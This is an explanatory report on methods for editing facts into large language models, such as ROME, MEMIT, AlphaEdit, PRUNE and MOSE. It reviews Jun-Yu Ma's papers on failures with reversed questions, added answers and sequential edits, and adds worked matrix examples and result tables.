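# What Jun-Yu Ma's papers reveal about the limits of editing facts into large language models

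## How facts are edited into a language model, and what Ma's papers test

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing specific facts that a trained language model gives, without retraining it. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and it absorbs many facts in the process. For example, a GPT model will continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". That fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so when a fact goes out of date there is no obvious entry to correct.

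Retraining a model on corrected text would work, but it is very expensive. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, give the example of a search model that has to keep up with breaking news. Fine-tuning, a short burst of extra training on the new fact alone, is cheaper but can damage what the model knows about other subjects. When Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on false facts, it adopted the new fact every time but then got nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong. An editing method should change one fact and leave the rest alone. Removing knowledge calls for the same precision, which is why Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, study editing alongside machine unlearning.

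Jun-Yu Ma, a researcher at the University of Science and Technology of China, has co-written six papers since 2023 on how far editing meets this standard. Most of the papers' experiments concern "locate-then-edit" methods, which find the layers that recall a fact and then rewrite weights there.

### A weight matrix as a memory

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The models they edit are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each word position separately using two weight matrices.

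Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts by running it three times on each prompt. The first run was normal, and in the second they added noise to the subject's name, so that the model tended to lose the answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token (word piece) of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed far more than attention, with peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points respectively.

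That experiment points to a step in the computation, but how the step works is a further hypothesis. On this account, the MLP's first matrix turns the model's representation of the subject into a vector k, the key. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to give a vector v = Wk, the value, which carries the information stored about the subject. Later attention layers use the value to produce the object. W is therefore a memory that holds many key-value pairs, and editing a fact means changing W so that one key returns a new value, v*.

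The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v* − Wk is the difference between what the memory should return for k and what it returns now. Multiplying it by kᵀ gives a matrix that acts only on the part of an input lying along k. Dividing by kᵀk, the squared length of k, scales the matrix so that k receives exactly this correction. Any other key q receives the same correction multiplied by (kᵀq)/(kᵀk), which measures how much q overlaps with k.

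For example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Take the key k = (1, 0) and the new value v* = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the edited W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), orthogonal to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), overlapping with it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

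The three rows show that the arithmetic allows three kinds of failure. The edited key now returns only the new value, which is a problem if the old answer was also true, as with a company that has several products. The orthogonal key still returns its old value, which is right for an unrelated fact but wrong if the key belongs to the edited fact asked in reverse, from object to subject. The overlapping key's output has undergone an unintended change, growing from length 1 to length 1.4, and a few thousand such shifts could add up. The example doesn't prove anything about real models, whose keys have thousands of entries and whose later layers may absorb or amplify a change.

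### What ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

Meng, Bau and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test the memory hypothesis. ROME computes the key k by averaging the subject's representation over short random texts that end in the subject's name. To find the value v*, it searches for a vector that makes the model predict the new object when that vector replaces the MLP's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to what it was, so that an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in London doesn't also stop the model from describing it as a tower.

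ROME also refines the update by replacing kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in both the numerator and the denominator, where C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. This steers the change away from directions that other facts use heavily. If C is the identity matrix, ROME's formula reduces to the simple one above. The method writes one fact at a time into one layer. Its inventors presented it as a tool for understanding how models store facts and did not claim that it suited large-scale use.

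MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, computes one update for many facts together, which is known as batch editing. Stack the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the gaps between wanted and current values as the columns of R. The update is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ stands for the keys already in memory, weighted by a number λ that the user sets (15,000 is typical). A larger λ protects old facts more and writes new ones less firmly. The formula is a least-squares compromise, so unlike ROME's it does not force each new key to return exactly its new value. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, the ones numbered 3 to 8 in GPT-J, because smaller changes to any one matrix tend to do less harm. It edits them in ascending order and recomputes the model's internal states after each, since a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

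MEMIT can make far more edits than ROME before it fails. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 96.7% of the editing prompts, compared with 21.0% for the model edited with ROME 10,000 times in a row. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative locate-then-edit method.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, object to compromising between new and old facts. They argue that earlier methods put too much weight on inserting the new fact and too little on keeping the old ones. AlphaEdit multiplies the update Δ by a projection matrix P, which removes every component that would act on a protected key. If K₀ holds the protected keys, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the old facts come out as before. A further term discourages changes to facts from earlier edits. The projection adds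 one line of code to MEMIT.

The guarantee is mathematically exact but holds only approximately in practice. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so K₀ comes from a sample, typically 100,000 Wikipedia triples. Real keys also have at least a small component in almost every direction, so a strict rule would leave no direction free for an edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free when the protected keys have almost no component along it (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01).

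The two-dimensional example shows how protecting one key can change the output for another. Suppose (0.8, 0.6) is on the protected list, and ignore AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the update. The edited matrix then has rows (0, 4/3) and (1, −1/3). The edit succeeds and the protected key still returns (0.8, 0.6), but the key (0, 1), which the plain update left alone, now returns (4/3, −1/3). In two dimensions, no other matrix can both make the edit and preserve the protected key's output. A real layer has many more dimensions, but experiments are needed to show how much an edit can change there without disturbing other keys.

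### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Papers on editing usually report three measures. Suppose someone edits a model so that the Eiffel Tower is in London.

- Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. It should now complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "London".
- Generalization is how often it gives the new answer to a paraphrase, such as "Where is the Eiffel Tower?"
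- Locality is how often answers to unrelated prompts stay as they were. The Louvre should still be in Paris.

The London example is a counterfactual edit, a deliberately false new fact. Researchers prefer such edits because a model that answers correctly after a true edit may have been able to do so before it. CounterFact, the test set that accompanied ROME, has 21,919 counterfactual edits. Its scoring is fairly lenient because an edit counts as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would not output it. By that standard, GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% before any editing, because it already gave some of the false objects a higher probability than the true ones.

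Locality scores depend heavily on which "unrelated" prompts the tester picks. CounterFact uses subjects that share the old answer, such as other things in Paris if the old answer was Paris, where spillover is likely. The older question-answering set zsRE draws an unrelated fact at random, and Meng, Bau and colleagues warned that this score is not a sensitive measure of damage. The score also had little room to fall in the MEMIT experiments, where unedited GPT-J answered only 27.0% of those random questions correctly.

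The three measures miss several effects of an edit, even when applied carefully. None of them tests whether the model can recall the new fact in reverse, from object to subject, although the ROME paper says that its edits are directional and that changing both directions takes two edits. They also don't check what happens to other true answers to the same question. MEMIT's set-up excludes that case, since a batch may not contain two different objects for the same subject and relation. A model could also score well on all three while losing general abilities such as reasoning or summarization, or collapse altogether after enough edits. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that any fixed benchmark samples a finite set of facts, and so gives little evidence of how editing affects everything else the model knows.

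### Ma's six papers

Ma's papers address these gaps in turn, first with tests and then increasingly with proposed repairs. Jia-Chen Gu and Zhen-Hua Ling co-authored all six, so agreement among the papers should not count as independent replication.

- October 2023: Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, ask whether an edited model can answer when the question runs from object to subject. The "reversal curse" is the failure of a model taught "A is B" to do so. Ma is first author, with equal credit to Gu. The paper came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* under a new title, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, with Hao-Xiang Xu listed first and Ma second.
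- ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference: Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, ask whether adding one answer to a list disturbs the others, a property they call additivity. Their benchmark is PEAK. Ma is first author.
- EMNLP 2024, a conference on language processing: Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, ask whether edits damage performance on tasks that have nothing to do with the edited facts. Ma is third author, after Gu and Xu, who share first place.
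- ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference: Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, ask why damage grows under sequential editing, where edits follow one another on the same model. Their proposed remedy is PRUNE. Ma is first author.
- Findings of NAACL 2025, a companion volume to a language-processing conference: Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, ask whether confining each edit to a few important dimensions keeps the matrix close to its original state. Xu and Ma are equal first authors.
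- January 2026: Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, ask whether multiplying W by a rotation-like matrix is safer than adding an update to it. The method is MOSE, and Xu, Ma and Ziqi Peng share first authorship.

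## Tests of single edits: reversed questions and lists of answers

Unedited language models already had trouble with reversed facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from Lukas Berglund's team in which GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. Ma and colleagues built the BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing) benchmark to test whether edited facts have the same problem.

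### How BAKE works

Some questions have a single answer in one direction and many in the other, so BAKE sorts relations into four types: one-to-one, one-to-many, many-to-one and many-to-many. "Developed" is one-to-many, because Apple developed many products but "iPhone is developed by" has one answer. For one-to-one and one-to-many relations, BAKE tests the edited model with both a reversed question and a yes/no judgment, using 4,694 edits across 25 relations. The other two types can have several correct answers in reverse ("William Shakespeare has written" could end with *King Lear* or *Hamlet*), so BAKE tests them only with a judgment, using 3,184 edits across 20 relations.

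In the paper's main example, the edit changes (Paris, capital of, France) to (Paris, capital of, England). The edited model should then complete "The capital of England is" with "Paris" instead of "London", and should answer yes when asked whether the capital of England is Paris.

Ma and colleagues kept an edit only if the unedited model gave London a higher probability than Paris on the reversed question. The score is the share of these edits after which the model gives Paris the higher probability, so every unedited model scores zero. For yes-or-no judgments, "yes" has to become more probable than "no".

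On Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.45% of the editing prompts but only 0.88% of the reversed questions and 30.24% of the judgments. WISE, which writes edits into a separate memory module, reached 4.08% on reversed questions. In-context editing (IKE) reached 51.78% by putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights. The older LLaMA-2 7B showed the same pattern.

| Method (LLaMA-2 7B) | Editing prompt | Paraphrase | Reversed question | Reversed judgment |
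|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.85% | 90.46% | 0.27% | 8.11% |
| ROME | 99.39% | 95.26% | 0.32% | 41.06% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.11% | 92.94% | 0.81% | 37.55% |
| GRACE | 98.05% | 28.85% | 2.54% | 41.88% |
| WISE | 99.71% | 88.42% | 3.12% | 43.87% |
| IKE | 96.34% | 90.89% | 45.79% | 76.45% |

IKE's scores suggest that these models can often reverse a fact given in the prompt, and that the difficulty is in using a fact stored in the weights. But IKE isn't really a substitute for editing the weights, because the user has to supply the fact every time and the context window limits how many facts fit. Ma and colleagues also warn that the method may lead to hallucinations.

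After a weight edit, the original answer's probability on reversed questions barely changes and the new answer hardly gains on it, so the low scores reflect a real lack of progress. In the 2023 version's figures for LLaMA-2, the new answer trailed the original by an average of 34.00 percentage points before editing and 33.86 points after ROME. On the editing prompts themselves, ROME put the new answer 96.44 points ahead.

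### What a failed reversal means

Some of BAKE's edits imply that the new answer to the reversed question is true, but not that it should be more probable than the old one. If Paris is the capital of England, London is wrong only if England has one capital. That assumption is reasonable for capitals, but similar assumptions are weaker in some of BAKE's other examples. One edit makes Scott Bradley the composer of the musical *Runaways*, and the edited model passes only if Bradley becomes more probable than the original composer, although a musical can have two composers. Another makes Hazel Hawke the wife of Norodom Sihanouk, the Cambodian king, who had several wives. A third makes Yates Center the capital of the West Midlands, though Yates Center could strictly still be the capital of somewhere else too.

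A perfectly logical model could therefore score well below 100%. But it should still give the new answer a much higher probability than before the edit, and the edited models barely raised it, so the objection doesn't explain scores near zero.

Judgments avoid this problem, since "yes" follows from the edit whatever else is true, but a model may lean towards "yes" for other reasons. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, point out that BAKE's filter used only the reversed question, so an unedited model could still answer yes to the judgment. They therefore argue that the zero baseline for judgments was carried over from the questions and never measured. They measured it themselves on two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Without any editing, the models answered yes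 to 30.59% and 18.15% of BAKE's judgments. These are different models from Ma's, so those numbers can't simply be subtracted from the LLaMA scores.

Ma's own figures are another reason for caution. On LLaMA-2, the probability of "yes" was on average 0.32 percentage points below that of "no" before editing and 0.10 points below it after ROME. A slight general drift towards "yes" could produce both this small shift and the rise from 0% to 40.78% reported in the 2023 version. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate codebook, matched ROME on judgments although it gave the new answer to few paraphrases. It would be odd for an edit to carry over to a reversed judgment more readily than to a rewording of the original question. However, fine-tuning scored only 8.11%, so a strong bias towards "yes" cannot be present in every edited model. A useful control would be to ask about a city that the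 edit never mentioned, such as whether the capital of England is Madrid.

The doubt about judgments matters for BIRD (Bidirectionally Inversible Relationship Modeling), the repair that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2023. BIRD uses an idea from older work on word vectors, where the vector for a subject plus the vector for a relation lands near the vector for the object. It adds terms to ROME's search for a new value. These terms pull "subject plus relation" towards the new object, and "object plus inverse relation" back towards the subject. On LLaMA-2, BIRD raised the judgment score from 40.78% to 42.72%, but the reversed-question score only rose from 0.26% to 0.28%. On GPT-2 XL, the reversed-question score fell from 3.44% to 2.91%. The 2023 abstract presented BIRD as an improvement on four models. The current version's abstract and conclusion focus on in-context learning instead, which seems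 right given these numbers.

### Why reversal fails

Part of the cause is how models are trained. A model trained to predict the next word learns to make B probable after A, but this doesn't make A probable after B. Lv and colleagues tested this with invented names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and a film she supposedly directed. They fine-tuned GLM, a model that can learn either by next-word prediction or by filling in blanks with text visible on both sides. With next-word prediction, the 2-billion-parameter and 10-billion-parameter versions both got 0% of the reversed questions right. With blank-filling, they got 88% and 74% respectively.

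That result does not show what changes inside a model that can reverse facts. If the model stores both directions of a fact in one structure, a single edit could update both, but if it stores them separately, an editor has to find and change each one.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, give evidence that a shared structure is possible. They trained 27 small models from scratch on 1,000 invented families, leaving out every "father" and "mother" fact for half the families. A model could still work out the missing facts from the children's side. All the models learned their training data perfectly, but only some inferred the missing facts, and only under stronger weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small.

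In a successful model they found what they call a bilinear structure. Let s and o be the model's internal vectors for a subject and an object. For each relation r there is a matrix M such that the score

f(s, o) = sᵀMo

is close to 1 when the fact is true and close to 0 when it is false. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, the transpose Mᵀ scores the same fact from the object's side. The transposed matrix for "husband" did in fact work as a matrix for "wife".

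Kim and colleagues then edited facts by fine-tuning one layer at a time, changing who a woman's husband was. In models with the bilinear structure, related facts usually changed to match, so the woman became the new husband's wife and he became the children's father. In models without it, the direct edit succeeded but the related facts mostly did not change. Across models, the strength of the structure predicted how well edits spread, with an R² of 0.939 (1 would be a perfect linear fit).

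The correlation is striking, but it comes from models of about 206 million parameters trained on eight family relations. Kim and colleagues say they have not verified how common such structures are in large pretrained models. They also edited by fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether a ROME edit would spread the same way.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, favor the view that models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. They studied models that had learned to answer reversed questions through training that masked words and required the model to restore them. When training never masked the source entity (A in "A is B"), the model never had to predict it, and reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they ran this test. The models seemed to need training on producing A from B.

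Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared internal states for 20 facts and found that a fact and its reverse lay far apart. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the change in internal state from a fact to its reverse. In a decoder model trained with masking, the classifier could not distinguish this from the change to an unrelated fact. In masked language models such as BERT, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source entity. They conclude that both kinds of model behave as if they stored a fact and its reverse separately, but they do not rule out a nonlinear link between them.

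The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The classifier looked for a consistent offset between two vectors. Kim and colleagues also tested for offsets, between the vectors for the two people in each fact, and found little sign of them even in a model whose bilinear probe was over 95% accurate. A test based on offsets could therefore miss a bilinear link. The papers also examined different internal states, one at the names and the other at the point where the model produces its answer, so neither result can confirm or refute the other.

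Guo and colleagues' editing results fit the separate-entry account better. Diffusion models use text on both sides of a blank, so in principle they can answer in either direction. Yet a forward edit alone barely changed reversed-question scores, which went from 22.35% to 22.52% on one model and from 20.26% to 20.13% on the other. Writing the reverse direction as well raised them to 42.03% and 72.97%, and fitting the edit to many partly masked versions of the statement raised them to 63.24% and 83.57%. Nobody has checked these models for bilinear structure, so they might lack it. Both accounts support writing both directions when editing a model today, since nobody has shown that an ordinary pretrained model will answer reversed questions correctly after a forward edit alone.

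### Adding one answer to a list

An edit should also change the model's answer to the reversed question, but it doesn't. Ma and colleagues designed PEAK (Perturbation Evaluation of Appending Knowledge) to look for unwanted side effects. Suppose a model can name several Apple products and someone edits it to add the iPhone 15. The edit passes the additivity test if the model still gives the older products as answers and doesn't become more likely to name products that Apple doesn't make.

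PEAK has 1,962 counterfactual additions and 993 real ones from events after 2021. Each question comes with about 10 true answers and 20 false ones. In the "hard" setting, the false answers are directly linked to the new answer in the database Wikidata; in the "random" setting, they are not. Before editing, Ma and colleagues removed answers until every true answer was more probable than every false one.

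Two scores then measure the damage, and higher is worse for both. AFF, the additive forgetting factor, covers the true answers, and ANF, the additive noising factor, covers the false ones:

AFF = 1 − (1 − RFF) × min(1, CPC)

ANF = 1 − (1 − RNF) × min(1, 1/FPC)

After an edit, RFF is the share of true answers that are less probable than the most probable false answer, and RNF is the share of false answers that are more probable than the least probable true answer. Both weight each answer by the sigmoid of its probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), which only ranges from 0.50 to 0.73, so all answers count almost equally. CPC is the total probability of the true answers after the edit divided by their total before it, and FPC is the same ratio for the false answers.

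For example, suppose an edit lowers the probabilities of three true answers from 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and the top false answer then has a probability of 0.06. Two of the three true answers are now below the false one, so RFF is about 0.66. Their total probability drops from 0.60 to 0.17, so CPC is about 0.28. AFF is therefore 1 − 0.34 × 0.28, or about 0.90.

When Ma and colleagues used ROME to make the counterfactual additions in LLaMA-2 7B, AFF was 93.05% and ANF was 82.47% in the hard setting. Locality, the usual test of side effects, was 94.40%, so it detected almost none of this disruption. In the random setting, AFF was lower at 83.80% and ANF at 52.25%, which means that false answers related to the new one gained the most.

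An AFF of 93% means that the true answers lost 93% of their probability, not that the model forgot 93% of them. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a new answer that takes most of the probability has to shrink the others. If the true answers lost nine-tenths of their probability but still ranked above every false answer, AFF would be 90%. ROME does give the new answer a very high probability, as its 96-point lead on BAKE's editing prompts shows. ANF is harder to explain this way, because adding a true answer shouldn't make false ones more probable.

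Some of the answers that the paper counts as false may be true. Its worked example adds China to the host countries of the Winter Olympics and lists Japan and Russia among the false answers, although Japan hosted the Games in 1972 and 1998 and Russia hosted them in 2014. If there are many such errors, ANF will overstate the noise. The damage was smaller for real additions than for counterfactual ones. For ROME on GPT-2 XL in the hard setting, AFF was 57.65% on real additions and 87.44% on counterfactual ones, while ANF was 33.84% on real additions and 69.80% on counterfactual ones.

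There is also a question of fairness to ROME, since its instructions were to make one answer probable and nobody told it about the others. To check this, Ma and colleagues ran ROME again with all the true answers as targets. They compared the result with their own repair, APP (Appending via Preservation and Prevention), which adds three penalties to an existing editing method:

- The first applies whenever a true answer's log probability is not at least 2 above that of a false answer, which amounts to being about 7.4 times as probable.
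- The second applies when a true answer becomes less probable than it was before the edit.
- The third applies when a false answer becomes more probable than it was before the edit.

| LLaMA-2 7B, hard setting | Efficacy | Locality | AFF | ANF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, given the new answer only | 99.69% | 94.40% | 93.05% | 82.47% |
| ROME, given all true answers | 100.00% | 95.48% | 50.27% | 64.91% |
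| ROME with APP | 100.00% | 96.22% | 43.11% | 20.14% |

Listing the true answers as targets accounts for about 43 of the 50 points by which AFF fell, and APP's penalties account for the other 7. Much of the forgetting therefore came from giving ROME targets that left out the true answers. ANF fell by about 18 points when the true answers were listed and by a further 45 with APP, so keeping false answers down took an explicit penalty.

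APP had an advantage in the hard setting because its penalties used false answers from that setting. The random setting is a better check, and APP still cut ROME's ANF there from 52.25% to 13.74%. Someone using APP would need to know at least some of the other true answers and some plausible wrong ones before making an edit. Ma and colleagues found that even a few of each helped.

They also caution that the text a model generates does not depend entirely on these probabilities, so the scores may differ from what happens in real use. PEAK does not test whether an edited model would still include the older products when asked to list Apple's products.

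## Many edits in a row: experiments and matrix theory

BAKE and PEAK test single edits, but keeping a model up to date would require many, made either in batches or sequentially as the facts change. Gu and colleagues, including Ma, tested how both approaches affect a model's general abilities. They used eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts: grade-school maths, inference between sentences, question answering with and without a supplied passage, dialogue, summarization, finding names in text and judging sentiment.

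They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME, MEMIT, KN and MEND. KN looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and changes them, while MEND trains a second network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight update. A single KN edit to LLaMA-1 lowered its scores on the tasks to nearly zero, a failure researchers call collapse. ROME did less harm per edit, but scores fluctuated and fell as its edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, larger batches of edits also lowered scores in most cases.

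Some failures may come from a method's design rather than the number of edits. In their MOSE paper, Xu and colleagues credit *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), by Akshat Gupta's team, with finding that ROME's use of two different key vectors is one cause of its failures. Some of the early evidence against ROME may therefore reflect a fixable flaw.

### Counting changed weights

Gu and colleagues measured how much ROME had changed GPT-2 XL's weights by dividing each weight's change by its original value. After one edit, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits, 72.8% had. They concluded that edits alter the weights too much and overfit the model to the new facts.

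Gu and colleagues' repair, RECT, keeps the 40% of elements in an update with the largest relative changes and sets the rest to zero. The edited models kept over 94% of their efficacy and generalization, more than with a random 40%. RECT also protected summarization and question answering, but sentiment analysis remained difficult, and Gu and colleagues left open whether the method would work for larger numbers of edits.

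Relative change is an odd measure of damage because it is large whenever the original weight is close to zero. A weight that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100%, and one that goes from 1 to 1.05 by 5%, although the second change is 50 times larger in absolute terms. So the counts show that changes spread through the matrix, but not how much they alter its output.

### What PRUNE's theorem bounds

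In the PRUNE paper, Ma and colleagues look for the cause in a property of the whole matrix, its condition number κ. A matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The condition number is the largest divided by the smallest. When κ is large, a small change to the matrix can greatly change the input needed to produce a given output.

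Suppose that W stores an old fact, so that Wk = v, and that an edit then adds ΔW. Ma and colleagues ask how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the same v. Their theorem puts an upper bound on that movement, relative to the length of k. If e is the size of the relevant part of ΔW relative to W, the first term of the bound is at most

κe / (1 − κe)

and the other terms also grow with κ. For example, let e be 0.0001. With κ = 1,000 the first term is about 11%, and with κ = 5,000 it is 100%. At κ = 10,000, κe reaches 1 and this form of the bound no longer applies, since it requires κe to be below 1.

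When Ma and colleagues edited LLaMA-2 7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, κ rose steeply, mainly because the largest singular value grew while the smallest barely moved. They traced this to the sum of all the updates, whose largest singular value grew as follows:

| Method | After 10 edits | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
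| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

MEMIT's figure rose 40-fold from 100 to 200 edits. It would only have doubled if the second hundred edits had repeated the first, so the later updates must have been larger or pointed more consistently in one direction. We would expect this if each new edit has to work on an already damaged model, though the table isn't enough to establish this explanation.

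PRUNE shrinks the largest singular values of the summed update and leaves the original W alone. If a singular value s of the update exceeds m, the largest singular value of W, PRUNE replaces it with

log(s) − log(m) + m

For MEMIT on LLaMA-2, the logarithm has base e. If m were 10, MEMIT's 935 would become about 14.5. A base closer to 1 restrains the update less. With base 1.2, which Ma and colleagues used for ROME, 935 would become about 35. They argue that shrinking the largest values loses little, because those values mostly contain redundant information from overlapping edits.

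### Results with PRUNE

Without PRUNE, LLaMA-2's performance on four general tasks was fairly stable for up to about 50 ROME or MEMIT edits and clearly worse beyond 100. MEND did serious damage within 10 to 20 edits. At 100 edits, MEMIT with PRUNE stayed close to the unedited model's performance, while MEMIT alone had fallen to nearly zero. PRUNE extended MEND's useful range only to about 20 edits. Larger models did not withstand editing better in these tests, as LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 were near zero after 300 MEMIT edits, while the much smaller GPT-2 XL was largely unchanged.

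Edits to concepts did more damage than edits to facts. When Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definition of a concept, the model mostly did not change which things it classified under that concept.

| ROME on LLaMA-2, concept edits | Efficacy | Locality | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 edits | 49.15% | 35.68% | 24.7% |
| 20 edits, with PRUNE | 75.66% | 71.7% | 63.54% |
| 100 edits | 28.25% | 5.68% | 0% |
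| 100 edits, with PRUNE | 46.22% | 64.06% | 53.17% |

PRUNE preserves much of the model here, but fewer than half of the new definitions remain after 100 edits. The inference task has two possible answers, so the 53.17% score is also close to chance.

Applying PRUNE repeatedly during a run works better than applying it once at the end. After 500 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 84.6% with repeated use and 56.80% with a single use.

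### Does the condition number cause the damage?

PRUNE's success shows that shrinking large updates helps, but it doesn't show that the condition number was the problem, because PRUNE reduces both the condition number and the size of the total update. Ma and colleagues' direct evidence is that sharp rises in the condition number often accompany rapid declines in general abilities. An upper bound can also rise without a rise in the quantity it bounds.

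Another gap between the theorem and the model is that the theorem concerns how far a key would have to move to recover the old value, while the model uses more or less the same key as before and gets a different value. For a fixed key, the difference in value is ΔW·k, which doesn't depend on κ. For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, κ is 1,000. Reducing the 0.01 to 0.0001 raises κ to 100,000 but changes the output for any key of length 1 by no more than 0.01. A better test would vary the condition number while holding the size of the update fixed.

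Editing Anchor Compression (EAC), the next repair from Ma's group, directly targets the size of the edited matrix's weights. Xu and colleagues measured the L1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values) of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL. Sequential editing raised this norm by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%.

EAC modifies the value vector v* that ROME or MEMIT writes, which has 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL. It multiplies each entry by the gradient of the editing loss, keeps the entries with the largest products (the "anchors") and sets the others to zero. It then retrains only the anchors, with a penalty on their size. On GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3 8B, EAC preserved over 70% of general abilities, but performance still declined after many edits.

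However, a stable norm doesn't guarantee safety, because a matrix can change completely while its norm stays the same, as MOSE illustrates.

### Rotating the matrix instead of adding to it

MOSE replaces W with RW, where R is an orthogonal matrix: a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Such a matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so neither the norm nor the condition number of W can change, however many edits follow. To choose R, MOSE minimizes

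λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

where K₀ holds the keys to protect, K₁ the keys to edit and V₁ their new values. The first term penalizes changes to old facts and the second penalizes failed edits. This is a standard problem with an exact solution.

The two-dimensional example from the start of the report shows why the first term matters. There W was the identity matrix, and the edit had to make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). A quarter turn does this exactly and keeps κ at 1, but the key (0, 1), which the plain additive update did not affect, now returns (−1, 0). A random rotation would also leave κ and the norm unchanged while pointing nearly every stored value in the wrong direction. The preservation of old facts in MOSE must therefore come from the penalty on changing them, not from the constant condition number.

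Xu and colleagues tested MOSE over 4,000 sequential edits. These are their CounterFact results for LLaMA-3 8B:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RECT | 56.88% | 32.88% | 25.17% |
| PRUNE | 78.86% | 71.40% | 57.63% |
| AlphaEdit | 90.18% | 82.60% | 78.31% |
| MOSE | 98.87% | 98.63% | 89.72% |

They also report that MOSE retained 95.73% of general abilities. Rotation does not fully explain these strong results, because MOSE also picks a layer to suit each fact and edits that layer and its two neighbours. Of the three versions Xu and colleagues compared, the one that used a single fixed layer performed worst.

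### How updates add up over a long sequence

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, object that PRUNE's theory considers individual edits and does not describe how the matrix evolves over a sequence. They instead bound the growth of the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and find that the bound depends on how an editor treats past edits.

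An editing method can ignore past edits, as repeated MEMIT does. It can add their keys to the list it protects, as AlphaEdit does. Or it can produce exactly the same matrix as a single batch edit of all the facts so far, an approach Liu and colleagues call batch-equivalent editing.

In their one-dimensional example of the difference, every key is 1, the protected knowledge also contributes 1 to the denominator, and every edit has the same gap r between the wanted and current values.

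| Treatment of past edits | Total change after t edits | Worst-case growth | Total after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | t × r/2 | Linear | 5,000r |
| Protects their keys | r/2 + r/3 + … + r/(t + 1) | Logarithmic | About 8.8r |
| Matches a batch edit | r × t/(t + 1) | Bounded | Just under r |

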